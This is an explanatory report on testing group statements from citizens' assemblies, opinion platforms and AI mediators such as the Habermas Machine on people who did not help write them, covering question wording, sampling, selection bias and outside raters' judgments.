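# Testing collective statements on people who took no part in writing them

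## What the test is and why participants' own approval is not enough

Citizens' assemblies, online opinion platforms and AI mediators all turn the views of many people into one or a few short texts that represent the group. The people who took part usually vote on the result and usually approve it. A further check is to show the result to people who did not take part and ask whether they also endorse it. Pollsters do this with assemblies' proposals, and researchers have begun to do it with statements that software writes or selects.

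The French Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together about 150 residents of France, recruited by telephone from randomly generated numbers. Between October 2019 and June 2020, they drew up measures to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues observed the sessions and report in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (2022) that the members voted on 44 blocks of proposals and approved 43. Nearly all of these won between 85% and 100% of the vote. The exception was a proposal to lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h, which passed with 60%. The Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2020) recorded 141 votes on the report as a whole, with 95% in favour.

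Pollsters then asked the public about some of the measures. Democracy International, which campaigns for direct democracy, cites an Odoxa survey in which 82% approved of writing environmental protection into the constitution, 74% of compulsory energy renovation for private buildings and 52% of a crime of ecocide. Only 26% approved of the 110 km/h speed limit. Elabe (2020), another polling firm, also found majorities for most measures and heavy opposition to the speed limit. Fabre, Apouey and colleagues (2021) found the same in *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?*, surveying two samples of about a thousand people, one before the convention published its proposals and one after.

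The public therefore agreed with the convention's members on most of what the pollsters asked about, but strongly rejected one measure. That measure had also passed only narrowly among the members, which was a warning, although their vote gave little idea of how large the public's rejection would be. Giraudet and colleagues write in their abstract that the convention failed to win significant support among the broader public, but the survey results in the body of their article show majorities above 65% for every measure that respondents considered as a referendum question. The public's distrust was of the process. Fabre and colleagues found that 58% of respondents who had heard of the convention agreed with more negative opinions about it than positive ones.

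A *refined statement* is a text produced from many people's views by deliberation, voting or an AI system, and offered as the group's position. The *participants* are the people whose opinions, votes or critiques went into it. *Fresh respondents* come from the same population but took no part in producing the statement and have not deliberated on it. *Endorsement* is a respondent's recorded approval of a statement, and it means little without the exact question. Odoxa asked whether people approved of a measure, while Elabe asked whether they were personally for or against it. The Connexion's *New poll* covers a survey in which 68% of people in France would "accept" the cut to 110 km/h for environmental reasons. Timing and sampling may explain part of the gap between 26% and 68%, but people can also accept a rule without approving of it. What people are asked to endorse matters as much as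 how the question is worded. The members voted on blocks of proposals and on a 460-page report, while the pollsters asked about single measures described in a line or two.

### Where refined statements come from

Mini-publics are small groups of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. A citizens' assembly is a large, long-running mini-public. In the French convention, which cost €6.7 million, members heard experts, split into five thematic groups and drafted measures. Between sessions, facilitators compiled the drafts, technical advisers assessed them and lawyers rewrote them as legal text. The members then took up the reworked version at their next session. Many people besides the members worked on the final wording, which is one reason to ask whose position it expresses.

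Online platforms such as Polis and Remesh work with much shorter texts. Participants write comments and vote on each other's, and software groups people by their voting patterns or demographics and picks out the comments that win agreement across the groups. The refined statement is then a selection of sentences that participants wrote, unless the organisers add a drafting step. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-4 to turn widely accepted comments into policy clauses, which experts and a further round of public consultation helped to refine. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI delegates in deliberation, describes Polis as a way to map disagreement rather than to produce one consensus statement, so anyone who presents its most popular comments as "the group's position" is making that choice themselves.

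Language models can also write the whole text. People submit their opinions, and the model drafts a position that the group might accept, as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does. It can instead draft a slate, a short set of statements meant to represent together a population's different views. Such a draft may combine points that no participant had put together, which is much of its appeal but also makes it hard to verify. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that with a thousand opinions as input, it is already hard to tell whether a group statement rests on opinions that the model invented.

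### Why participants' approval may not carry over

The text may simply fit the people who produced it. Consensus tools, software that writes or selects statements to win agreement across a group, are explicitly designed to achieve this fit. The Habermas Machine generates many candidate statements, predicts from each person's written opinion how that person would rank them, and returns the winner of this simulated election. According to Tessler and colleagues, the election step contributed more than any other part of the system to the groups' high endorsement. Those groups had at most five members, so the winning text was the one that best matched the predicted preferences of five people or fewer.

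Assemblies fit their texts to their members more slowly, and sometimes by leaving things out. At the start of the French convention, 72 of 136 members surveyed supported a higher carbon tax. In the second session, a few members vehemently interrupted a discussion of the tax with economists, and the convention never returned to it, except to vote at the end for a five-year moratorium on discussing any increase. A text that omits what divides its authors has a good chance of pleasing them, but outsiders may have wanted an answer on that point.

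The work participants put into a text may also raise their approval of it, but the evidence for this is thin. Members of the convention attended seven three-day sessions, and some came to feel, as Giraudet and colleagues put it, that their measures were "too good to be left for others to decide". Yet each member had helped to draft only about a fifth of the measures, and nearly all the blocks of measures passed easily. Giraudet and colleagues point instead to trust between the working groups, whose members rated their confidence in one another's work at 7.8 out of 10, and to the block vote, which made it hard to reject one measure without rejecting others in the same block. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants approved of revised statements more than first drafts, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort participants had spent.

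People may also gain something from the act of approving. *Moral Inversion* (2026), a theoretical paper, models such gains and finds that, under its main assumption, they make an observed consensus less reliable evidence that its content is correct. Without that assumption, the effect can reverse. The paper is not about assemblies, but someone voting on a final report among colleagues of nine months plausibly has more to gain from approving it than a stranger filling in a questionnaire.

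Deliberation itself is also supposed to change minds. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that in a deliberation on AI policy, 53.1% of participants changed their stance on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and 30.0% changed it on whether the market should settle AI's impact on industry. Fabre and colleagues compared the answers of 28 convention members on six climate policies in the first and fourth sessions. On average, 46% answered differently the second time, and 13% switched between approval and disapproval. The share in favour of a policy moved by nine points on average, against four points between the two samples of the general public. This comparison is weak evidence, because nine points among 28 people is only two or three people. The one large shift was in support for denser cities, which rose from 28% to 60%.

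A fresh respondent has been through none of this and reads the text from roughly the position where the participants started. People disagree about whether that is a reason to discount the respondent's verdict or the participants'. When the convention's members debated a referendum, some favored the participants' judgment, arguing that the public would not vote in as "enlightened" a way as members could.

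Participants may also have differed from the public before they began deliberating. The firm that recruited for the convention contacted 96,500 people, of whom about 4,100 expressed interest in taking part. It filled quotas for gender, age, occupation, education, region and type of settlement, but not for views on climate change. Fabre and colleagues still judge the result broadly representative, though they found members more trusting than the public and somewhat more favourable to climate policy at the outset. About 87% of members were confident that randomly selected citizens could deliberate productively, compared with about three in ten of the public. Members answered these questions after the convention had opened, so their first day together may explain part of the difference.

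### The comparison with held-out data

Statisticians face a similar problem when they judge a model. A model tends to score well on the data used to fit it, partly because it also fits chance features of those data. Statisticians therefore usually set some data aside, fit the model to the rest, and score it on the data they set aside. A refined statement can likewise be tested on people who took no part in refining it.

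Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Generative Social Choice*. A "generation sample" of 100 US residents wrote their views on abortion policy, a language model helped turn these into five statements, and a "validation sample" of 100 other residents rated the statements. The generation sample never saw the resulting statements, so their effort and group loyalty could not inflate the ratings. However, this also means there are no participants' ratings to compare with the strangers' ratings.

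Where both scores exist, the quantity of interest is the gap

A_P − A_F,

where A_P is the share of participants who endorse the statement and A_F the share of fresh respondents who do so on the same question. For the French speed limit the gap is about 60 − 26 = 34 percentage points, with the reservation that members cast a vote and Odoxa's respondents answered a survey. In statistics the held-out data normally come from the same source as the rest, and a gap of this kind indicates overfitting. Here it does not indicate fit alone. Fresh respondents also differ from participants in what they have invested, in what they have learned and perhaps in who they are, and a single subtraction lumps all of this together. To isolate the fit one would need, for instance, people recruited in the same way who had deliberated on the same issue in a separate group.

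The comparison fails more seriously because a refined statement may have no true answer to match, whereas a model that predicts house prices can be checked against the prices at which houses sold. A respondent is the authority on whether a statement captures her own view, so her rating of that works rather like a recorded price. But if she says that she supports a motorway limit of 110 km/h, she is reporting an attitude, and the limit may be a good or a bad idea whatever she thinks. Fish and colleagues face a version of this problem even when agreement is the only goal. Nobody can search all possible statements for the one that would win the most agreement, so the model's statement can't be measured against a known best.

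### Quality and palatability

Splitting the quality of a statement into fidelity, soundness and specificity helps clarify what endorsement might be evidence of. A statement can be strong on one and weak on another.

Fidelity is how accurately the statement reflects the members' views. A statement loses fidelity if it omits a minority's objection, however well written it is, or if it replaces the members' preference with an adviser's. People who took no part in writing the statement cannot judge its fidelity well because they have not seen the members' opinions, and can say only whether it reflects their own.

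Soundness concerns the reasons: whether the facts are right and the proposals would do what their authors intend. The French convention voted with only rough estimates, on a scale from low to high, of what each measure would do for emissions, and with no estimate of their combined effect. The public noticed some such doubt. Among 761 people who knew of the proposals, Elabe's *Les Français et la politique environnementale* (2020) found 49% who thought that they would be effective in improving the state of the environment and 50% who thought that they would not. This was within days of the same firm's finding of majority support for most of the measures it had listed. People can evidently favour a measure and doubt that it will work. (The 50% are of course no more an authority on the effects of climate policy than the 49%.)

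Specificity is how far a statement settles what to do. Konya and colleagues developed medical guidelines for AI assistants, and an early clause called for options based on research from "trusted sources" but did not say which ones. After doctors objected, the team added a clause that ranks medical sources from society guidelines down to a single doctor's opinion. A reader who likes the vague version may well dislike the ranking, but only the ranking settles what an assistant should do when two sources conflict. Konya and colleagues use "quality" to mean clarity and expert knowledge, and distinguish it from how well a policy represents the public. They concede that their process includes no objective way to measure quality.

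However, approval can also reflect palatability, a statement's power to win approval through features unrelated to its quality, such as vagueness or fluent prose. Tessler and colleagues warn that scaling up to large groups and optimising for endorsement could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance", although the statements in their small groups were informative. Fish and colleagues rejected one definition of representation because they expected it to yield slates of vague, inoffensive statements. Both groups build these systems, so their predictions are informed, but neither measured the effect.

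Testing a statement on people who took no part in writing it removes the effects of participants' loyalty to a text they worked on and of the text being tailored to them. But it offers little protection against empty statements, because a sentence that commits nobody to anything can please an outsider as easily as an author. Statements with the least content may even be the easiest to get approved by new respondents. We therefore need evidence on whether participants' approval carries over to outsiders and, where it does, whether that shows a good statement or only an agreeable one.

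## Choosing the respondents, the question and the score

A figure such as "75% of the public endorse this statement" depends on whom the researchers asked, what they asked, what else they showed the respondents and how they counted the answers. Published tests differ on all of these, so their percentages are rarely comparable.

### Who counts as fresh

For a national assembly, new respondents should come from the country's adults. The right population is less clear for the Habermas Machine's small groups. A text written for five people needs to satisfy only those five, so a low rating from strangers would not mean it had failed.

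Researchers also have to keep earlier participants out of the sample. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI models' answers to political questions. They recruited on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, barred anyone who had taken one of their pilot surveys and accepted one submission per person. Konya and colleagues used the same website for all three rounds of their policy process and do not mention barring people from earlier rounds. A few repeat participants would do little harm. If a share c of the sample took part in producing the statement, the measured endorsement is

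A_F + c(A_P − A_F),

where A_P is again the endorsement among participants and A_F the endorsement among fresh respondents. If past participants make up a tenth of the sample and the gap is 20 points, the result is 2 points too high. The error grows when organisers draw on a small pool, such as the residents of one town.

Random sampling gives everyone in the population a known chance of selection. Quota sampling fixes the proportions of certain groups and fills them with whoever volunteers, which is cheaper, but the sample can still differ from the population in ways the quotas don't cover. Konya and colleagues balanced their samples to match the US census, yet their respondents were more excited about AI than the Americans in a comparable Pew survey, and people excited about AI were more likely to support the guidelines. In the most skewed case, the medical guidelines, they estimate that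 true support could be as much as 10% lower than the 75% they measured. That would be 65% if they mean percentage points, or about 68% if they mean a tenth of the measured support.

Quotas therefore help most when they cover whatever divides opinion on the statement. Fish and colleagues, studying abortion, stratified by gender and 2020 presidential vote. Stray and colleagues aimed for 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals, with extra conservatives because their pilots had leaned liberal. Conservatives were slow to sign up, so the researchers raised the pay from $2.25 to $3.00.

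Deciding how much respondents may read before they answer is harder. Most people have never thought about how an AI assistant should rank medical evidence, and without some explanation they would be reacting to unfamiliar words. But the organisers write the explanation, and they usually want the statement to do well. Konya and colleagues gave their final samples of about 1,000 people an introduction to the issue, an account of how the policy came about, the policy itself and a list of reasons for and against supporting it. The respondents then voted on each clause and finally on the whole policy. The researchers also asked about the whole policy before the clause votes, and support was lower at that point every time. The 75–81% support they report presumably comes from the later vote, since their discussion guide puts the overall question last. Going through the clauses may have helped people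 understand the policy, but those who had just said yes to most of the clauses may also have found it awkward to reject the whole.

A respondent who has read a page of arguments can still count as fresh, because she has not exchanged reasons with anyone. But her answer shows how the public would respond after reading the same page, and the public usually won't read it. A simple safeguard is to give the page to a random half of the sample and report the results for both halves.

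### What the question asks

Researchers record endorsement with at least four kinds of question, and the same statement can score very differently on each. Suppose an assembly proposes to cut the motorway speed limit to 110 km/h near large cities for a two-year trial, and a pollster asks 100 people four questions about the proposal. The numbers are invented.

| Respondents' own view | Do you agree with it? | Does it capture your view? | Could you accept it as the group's position? | Do you prefer it to an immediate nationwide cut? |
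|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 want 110 km/h everywhere now | yes | no | yes | no |
| 25 want a trial near cities | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 20 would keep 130 km/h but could live with a trial | no | no | yes | yes |
| 25 reject any cut | no | no | no | yes |
| **Share answering yes** | **55%** | **25%** | **75%** | **70%** |

The 30 people who want a nationwide cut agree with the trial because it is a step towards one, but it leaves out most of what they want. On the preference question, the 25 people who reject any cut choose the trial only because the alternative is worse for them. If the alternative had been the current limit, these 25 would have chosen it, along with the 20 who would rather keep 130 km/h, and the trial would have won 55%.

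The right question depends on what the organisers want to claim. If they present the text as a summary of what people think, they should ask whether it captures respondents' views. For a compromise, they should ask whether respondents could accept it, and for a proposal that might go to a referendum, whether they agree with it. Results are misleading when organisers ask one question and report the answer to another, for instance by saying that 75% agree with a text when 75% said they could accept it.

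Few studies use more than one of these questions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Habermas Machine, is an exception. Group members answered "do you personally agree with this statement?", rated the quality of the argument regardless of their own opinion, ranked the candidate statements, and then chose between the winning first draft and the winning revision. Fish and colleagues asked "how well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?" *Hidden Consensus* is one of two recent papers that ask about acceptability. The other, *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026), used the question "How acceptable is each suggestion?" and a slider from 1 to 100. Its 50 participants answered from the perspective of a person whose story they had just read, so their ratings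 are guesses about what somebody else would accept rather than endorsements.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026), a study of AI models' responses in Malaysia, examines the difference between what people accept and what they prefer. If raters pick only the best response, the data will not show whether most of them would also have accepted another. The study gave each prompt to three people and counted two out of three as a majority. This is enough to show that several responses can be acceptable, but it is weak evidence about the population, because a response that only 40% of people accept would still be accepted by at least two of three raters about 35% of the time.

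The best evidence on wording comes from Stray and colleagues, whose raters judged each text on five statements, including "I approve of this AI response", "This AI response is fair" and "This AI response includes my view". The answers correlated strongly, and the researchers conclude that all five measure a single underlying attitude, though each rater answered all five on one screen, which may have made the answers more alike. However, when answers were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, balanced responses that gave both sides scored at most 0.02 lower on fairness than responses that took the rater's own side, but about 0.06 lower on approval. Among conservatives rating responses on abortion, approval was 0.26 lower. A researcher who asked only about fairness would conclude that representing both sides barely lowers ratings.

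These raters judged answers to a question, not proposals. On all 20 issues, at least one kind of response scored above 0.60 with both sides, even though they disagreed about the issue. People can approve of a text that describes their disagreement fairly without being any closer to agreeing on what to do.

The result also depends on the answer scale and the cut-off. A score of 0.60 is an average, so it does not mean that 60% approved. The average is 0.50 if everyone answers "neither agree nor disagree", but also if half strongly agree and half strongly disagree. Fish and colleagues used seven levels from "very poorly" to "exceptionally", with "well" as the midpoint, to encourage finer distinctions among favourable answers. They matched each respondent to one statement from their slate and report that 84 out of 100 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by it. Counting only "exceptionally"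 would have given 54, and counting everyone from "well" upwards would have given 99.

Researchers must also decide how to count people who do not answer. If 60 respondents endorse a statement, 20 reject it and 20 have no opinion, endorsement is 60% of everyone or 75% of those with an opinion. Such choices can have a large effect. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) scored the same 100 human groups in several ways. It found full consensus in 24% of them when it carried forward the solutions recorded by the dataset's own tracker, 52% when it used the answers members actually submitted, and 57% when it counted only members who had posted at least one message.

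### What to compare the statement with

A result of 75% could be excellent or mediocre, depending on how other texts would have scored with the same people. A comparison statement provides a reference point. It is a text from outside the process under test that the same respondents rate in the same way.

Stray and colleagues had a language model write responses that argued for one side of each issue, which gives a rough ceiling and floor for approval. Conservatives' approval averaged 0.74 for conservative responses and 0.47 for liberal ones. The balanced responses scored 0.68, more than three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling, and the result for liberals was almost identical. Without this comparison, a reader might take 0.47 for lukewarm endorsement, even though people gave that score to responses that argued against them.

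A comparison can also show how much of a good score comes from the process. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write a second slate directly from the same survey answers, without their multi-step method. Of the same 100 respondents, 78 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by it, against 84 for the slate from the full method. A capable model can therefore achieve most of the full method's score in a single step. The 6-point advantage is also uncertain. Its margin of error is about ±5 points if only six people felt this well represented by one slate but not the other, and about ±12 if as many did as these totals allow.

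The comparison should be fair. Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine's statements with those of human mediators, whom they trained and paid a bonus for winning. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. But its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings. The machine's statements were still endorsed more after the researchers controlled for length. It is better to remove such differences beforehand, as Stray and colleagues did by capping responses at 150 words, removing formatting and hiding which model wrote each one. The order of the texts should be random.

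Organisers can also make a statement look good by comparing it with a weak alternative. A useful comparison is with what people would otherwise get, such as the current policy or a plain summary that a model writes from one instruction.

### The scores and their margins of error

The simplest score is the overall share,

A_F = (number of fresh respondents who endorse the statement) / n,

where n is the number of fresh respondents. If a random sample gives a share p, the 95% margin of error is roughly

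± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 75% support, the margin of error is about ±2.7 points with 1,000 respondents and ±8.5 with 100. Halving it requires four times as many respondents. The formula is less accurate for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. Fish and colleagues use Jeffreys intervals, which work better in these cases. For their 84 out of 100, the interval is roughly 76% to 90%. No such formula corrects for a skewed sample. Konya and colleagues' possible overestimate of 10% would remain even if they had asked a million people on the same website. Several ratings from one person also provide less information than the same number of ratings from different people.

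A high overall share can hide a group that rejects the statement. Lowest-group support, which Konya and colleagues call bridging support, is

L = min(A_1, A_2, …, A_K),

where A_1 to A_K are the shares endorsing the statement in each of K groups. The groups may be demographic or may come from people's voting patterns. Konya and colleagues found lowest-group support of 70–75% for their three policies, across groups by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. They acknowledge that the measure ignores how large each group is and depends entirely on the least favourable one. They therefore suggest a weighted average as an alternative, in which group j has the weight

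e^(α(L − A_j)) × s_j^β.

Here s_j is the group's share of the population. When α is 0 and β is 1, the result is the overall support, and as α grows it approaches the lowest group's support. For example, if there are five groups of equal size, four with 80% support and one with 50%, the overall support is 74%, the lowest group's support is 50%, and α = 5 gives 64%. Calculation can't determine which figure is fair, because that depends on how much weight a dissenting minority should have.

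The win rate against a comparison statement is

W = (number who prefer the refined statement + half the number of ties) / n.

When two texts are compared, a win rate of 50% means that they did equally well. Stray and colleagues instead compare eight kinds of response, and use "win rate" for the share of issues on which a kind had the highest approval from one side. The balanced responses won only 5% of the time with either side, because each side usually preferred the response that took its side. But if we exclude any response that another beat with both sides, the balanced one came closest to equal approval from the two sides on 60% of issues. Someone looking for common ground would therefore choose the balanced responses despite their low win rates.

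The gap between participants and fresh respondents, A_P − A_F, has a margin of error too. When both figures come from samples, their errors combine:

± 1.96 × √(A_P(1 − A_P)/n_P + A_F(1 − A_F)/n_F),

where n_P and n_F are the numbers of people in each sample. If 90% of 150 sampled participants and 75% of 1,000 fresh respondents endorse a statement, the gap is 15 points, give or take about 5.5. When every member of an assembly votes, there is no sampling error on that side. But a different assembly might have written a different text, and the margin of error does not cover that.

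### When the best of many statements goes to a test

Consensus tools usually produce many candidate statements and keep the ones that score highest. Suppose that thirty statements each have true support of 70%, and that 200 people rate each one. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 points. The highest of the thirty scores will on average be about two standard errors too high, or about 77%. With new respondents, the same statement will on average score 70%. The 77% figure assumes independent errors. If the same 200 people rate all thirty statements, the inflation is usually smaller, because a sample of unusually generous raters raises all the scores together.

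This is selection inflation, the overestimate that arises when organisers choose statements for high approval and report the same votes that chose them. Statisticians call it the winner's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, analyse it for companies that test several versions of a product and launch the best performer. For two options with true means μ_1 and μ_2 and estimates m_1 and m_2, they show that

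E[max(m_1, m_2)] ≥ max(μ_1, μ_2).

The higher of two noisy estimates is on average at least as high as the better option really is.

Berman and colleagues distinguish the winner's overestimate from the loss caused by picking the wrong winner, which they call regret. Suppose the winning statement scored 77% but has true support of 70%, while another candidate has true support of 73%. The overestimate is 7 points and the regret is 3 points. Fresh respondents who rate only the winner will reveal the overestimate but not the regret, because they never see the better candidate.

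A fresh sample removes the inflation because its errors are unrelated to the choice of winner. Researchers without one can split the original raters at random, choose the winner with one half and score it with the other. In cross-fitting, they then swap the halves and average the two results. Splitting leaves fewer people for both choosing and scoring, and the two halves may produce different winners. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that no correction was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting did best when the options were similar, and the uncorrected score did best when they differed greatly. Corrections also tend to make estimates less precise, sometimes so much that researchers can no longer tell whether the winner beats the existing option. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) instead adjust the margin of error, using a method that adapts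 to how strong the selection was.

Konya and colleagues used as raw material the participants' responses with the highest agreement in whichever group agreed least, so the agreement figures for those responses are probably inflated. Their final support figures avoid this inflation because they come from a new vote on one finished policy. Stray and colleagues found that every issue had a response above 0.60 with both sides, but they picked the best of eight kinds of response using the same ratings they report, which inflates the result. The effect is probably small, since each kind of response had around 90 ratings per side on each issue.

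### Why the lowest group looks too low

Lowest-group support has the opposite error. Suppose five separate groups of 100 people each have true support of 75%. The standard error in each group is 4.3 points, and the lowest of five such results falls on average 1.16 standard errors below the truth. The lowest group will therefore show about 70% on average, and support will appear weaker there even though it is the same in all five groups. With twenty groups of this size, the lowest would show about 67%.

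A fresh sample does not help here, because the researchers look for the lowest group again in the new data, whereas in the example of the thirty statements they use the new votes only to measure a winner already chosen from the old ones. Chance can therefore lower the result as much as before, and the second survey will also show about 70%, probably in a different group.

One remedy is to choose the group before the second survey. If the first survey finds the lowest support among people over 65, the second should report support among people over 65, even if another group is now lower. In the example, that figure will average 75%. When groups really differ, this method slightly overstates the lowest group's support, because the first survey sometimes picks a group that is not truly the lowest. Larger groups also reduce the original error, but slowly. With 400 people in each group, the lowest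 will still show about 72.5%.

Researchers can also estimate how much of the spread between groups is noise. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied how an AI model's accuracy differs between groups, but their mathematics applies equally to endorsement. They show that

expected variance between group results = true variance between groups + average sampling variance.

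In the example, the sampling variance is 75 × 25/100 = 18.75 squared points. The expected variance between the five results is the same, which leaves no variance to attribute to real differences. The researchers can then pull each group's result towards the overall average, which is called shrinkage. If noise accounts for all of the variance, every group moves to the average, and if it accounts for half, every group moves halfway. Five groups give only a rough estimate of the true variance, so the corrected figures need wide margins of error too. Lum and colleagues warn against relying on the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing samples from the data. Each redraw adds noise to data that already exaggerate the differences, so the resulting intervals can miss the true value far more often than they should.

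Konya and colleagues chose groups of at least 100 people each. Their range for lowest-group support (70–75%) was five or six points below their range for overall support (75–81%). Chance alone would produce a gap of about that size among five groups of 100 with identical views. The comparison is inexact because many of their groups were larger and all of them overlapped, but the real differences between groups may be smaller than these figures suggest.

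Both errors occur together when a consensus tool picks the statement with the highest support in its lowest group. Suppose thirty statements each have true support of 75% in all five groups of 100, and again assume independent errors. Measured support in the lowest group will be about 70% for a typical statement but about 75% for the winner, because the tool picks the statement whose lowest group scored highest by chance. In a fresh sample of the same size, the winner's lowest group will score about 70%. The 75% was correct by accident and the 70% is too low, but the organisers may conclude that their statement does less well with outsiders. They can avoid this by calculating in advance the lowest-group score they would expect if all groups agreed equally, and comparing the fresh result with that figure.

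## One group statement: the Habermas Machine and its outside raters

The Habermas Machine writes one statement for a small group. Tessler and colleagues tested it in 2023 on questions of British policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and collected judgments from the groups and from people outside them. According to *habermas machine*, a LessWrong explainer, it has become the standard example of AI used to improve group discussion. The machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so its results are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

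### How the system produces a statement

The members of a group, usually five, never talk to one another. Each has five minutes to write a private paragraph on the question, normally an opinion with some reasons. A 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla then generates 16 candidate statements from all the paragraphs. The researchers had trained it on statements that earlier participants rated highly for quality.

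A much smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates. It reads one member's paragraph together with one candidate and returns a score. The researchers trained it on earlier participants' rankings, which they broke down into pairs, using the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, the probability that a member prefers statement a to statement b is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b))),

where r_a and r_b are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance.

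The system then runs a simulated election among the candidates, combining the predicted rankings by the Schulze method. This method compares candidates in pairs by counting how many members rank one above the other, and has a rule for resolving circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It suits candidates written by a language model because several of the 16 may be near-copies. Suppose three of five members prefer all three wordings of a compromise to a harder line, but each ranks a different wording first, while the other two members prefer the harder line. The harder line would win with two votes if only first choices counted, but every wording of the compromise beats it by three to two in the pairwise count.

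The winning statement goes to the members. In the main experiments, the researchers ran the procedure several times to give members several winners to rate and rank. A real election under the same rule then picked one, and each member wrote a critique of it. The system used the opinions, the critiques and the first winner to produce new candidates, and the members voted again. Finally, they chose between the best first draft and the best revision. The round took about 15 minutes.

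Nearly every step favours the text that this group will like, and none takes account of anyone outside it. No step checks facts either, and the researchers acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues explain that they deliberately prioritised aggregating opinions fairly over evaluating their substance.

In one session, which the LessWrong explainer takes from the study's supplementary materials, five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement was mainly against it and proposed that the government should invest in raising turnout without coercion, which nobody in the group had suggested. By the end, four of the five opposed fining people who do not vote. An outsider could have judged the turnout proposal on its merits, but could not have known from the statement alone that the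 model had added it.

### The groups' verdict

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators had some training, though they are described as untrained in the explainer, but were not professionals. They could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay. Members saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The researchers' statistical model estimates this share at 57.5%, with a 95% interval from 53.5% to 61.4%.

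When asked "do you personally agree with this statement?", members also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements than with the mediators', with an odds ratio of 1.36. This means that if half of the ratings for the mediators' statements were "agree" or better, about 58% of those for the machine's would be. The odds ratio for quality was 1.54, which gives about 61% by the same calculation. The machine's advantage may therefore have been larger on quality than on agreement, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

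The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average than the mediators', even though the researchers had tried several ways of getting mediators to write more. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. But length also affected members' rankings, and the researchers reported no such control for those, so length may explain some of the 56%.

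Members knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. In a letter to *Science*, which published the study, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people may have trusted the system because they thought it objective, and that this trust may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* (2025) summarises their argument. Researchers can easily test it by showing fresh respondents a statement without revealing who or what wrote it.

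The researchers tested the critique stage on three further cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups. In the final choice, members preferred the revised statement to the first draft 68%, 64% and 66% of the time, and the preference remained after the researchers controlled for length. However, members always saw the revision later and after more work, which may itself have raised their approval, an effect psychologists call effort justification.

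The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, then ranked statements from a system that used the critiques and from one that did not. Members ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, again after controlling for length. Effort cannot explain this preference, because members did the same work in both cases. It may still have raised their approval of all the statements, which a comparison within the same group cannot reveal. A member who finds her own objection answered in the revised text also has a reason to like it that an outsider lacks.

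Discussion through the machine also brought members' opinions closer together. Before and after the session, they said whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentage who agreed and the percentage who disagreed, so a five-person group split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60. On average, the score rose by about eight points (8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 in the three cohorts), equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups split three to two. In a separate cohort of 372 people, members read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement, and agreement did not rise.

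This movement is a reason to expect less support from outsiders, whose opinions have not shifted. But the members' own accounts suggest that it does not fully explain their support for the group statement. They said their view had moved closer to the group's on 30.1% of occasions and had not changed on 60.3%. When asked which text best expressed their current view, they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph 66.6% of the time. So on at least 26.9% of occasions (60.3 + 66.6 − 100), a member reported no change of view and still thought the group's text expressed that view better than their own paragraph did.

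Better writing could explain this, and would please outsiders as well. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may also endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process, even if it does not match their own view. Someone who reads only the statement has not been through that process.

### What the outside raters judged

The researchers also asked 155 people who had not been members of the groups to rate the statements from the comparison with human mediators. They rated nine dimensions of quality, with about five raters for each statement. These are the results that the article describes:

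| What the raters judged | Machine's statements compared with mediators' | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and informative | more | 0.449 | 0.001 |
| Illogical | less | −0.26 | 0.022 |
| Captures the majority's view | better | 0.225 | 0.037 |
| Expresses the writer's own opinion | less | −0.226 | 0.028 |
| Fair summary of the opinions | no significant difference | | |
| Includes the minority's view | no significant difference | | |
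| Polarising | no significant difference | | |

The results for clarity and informativeness are the firmest. With nine dimensions tested at once, some may differ by chance, and only these two have p-values below about 0.006, the threshold for a strict correction. They are also the dimensions on which an extra 20 words could help most, and the article mentions no control for length in these ratings.

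The ratings measure fidelity more fully than soundness or specificity, the other two parts of quality. On fidelity, the machine did better at representing the majority's view but no better at representing the minority's. For soundness, raters judged whether a statement was illogical, but a logical statement can still be wrong about the facts. The rating closest to specificity was informativeness, though an informative text can leave open what to do.

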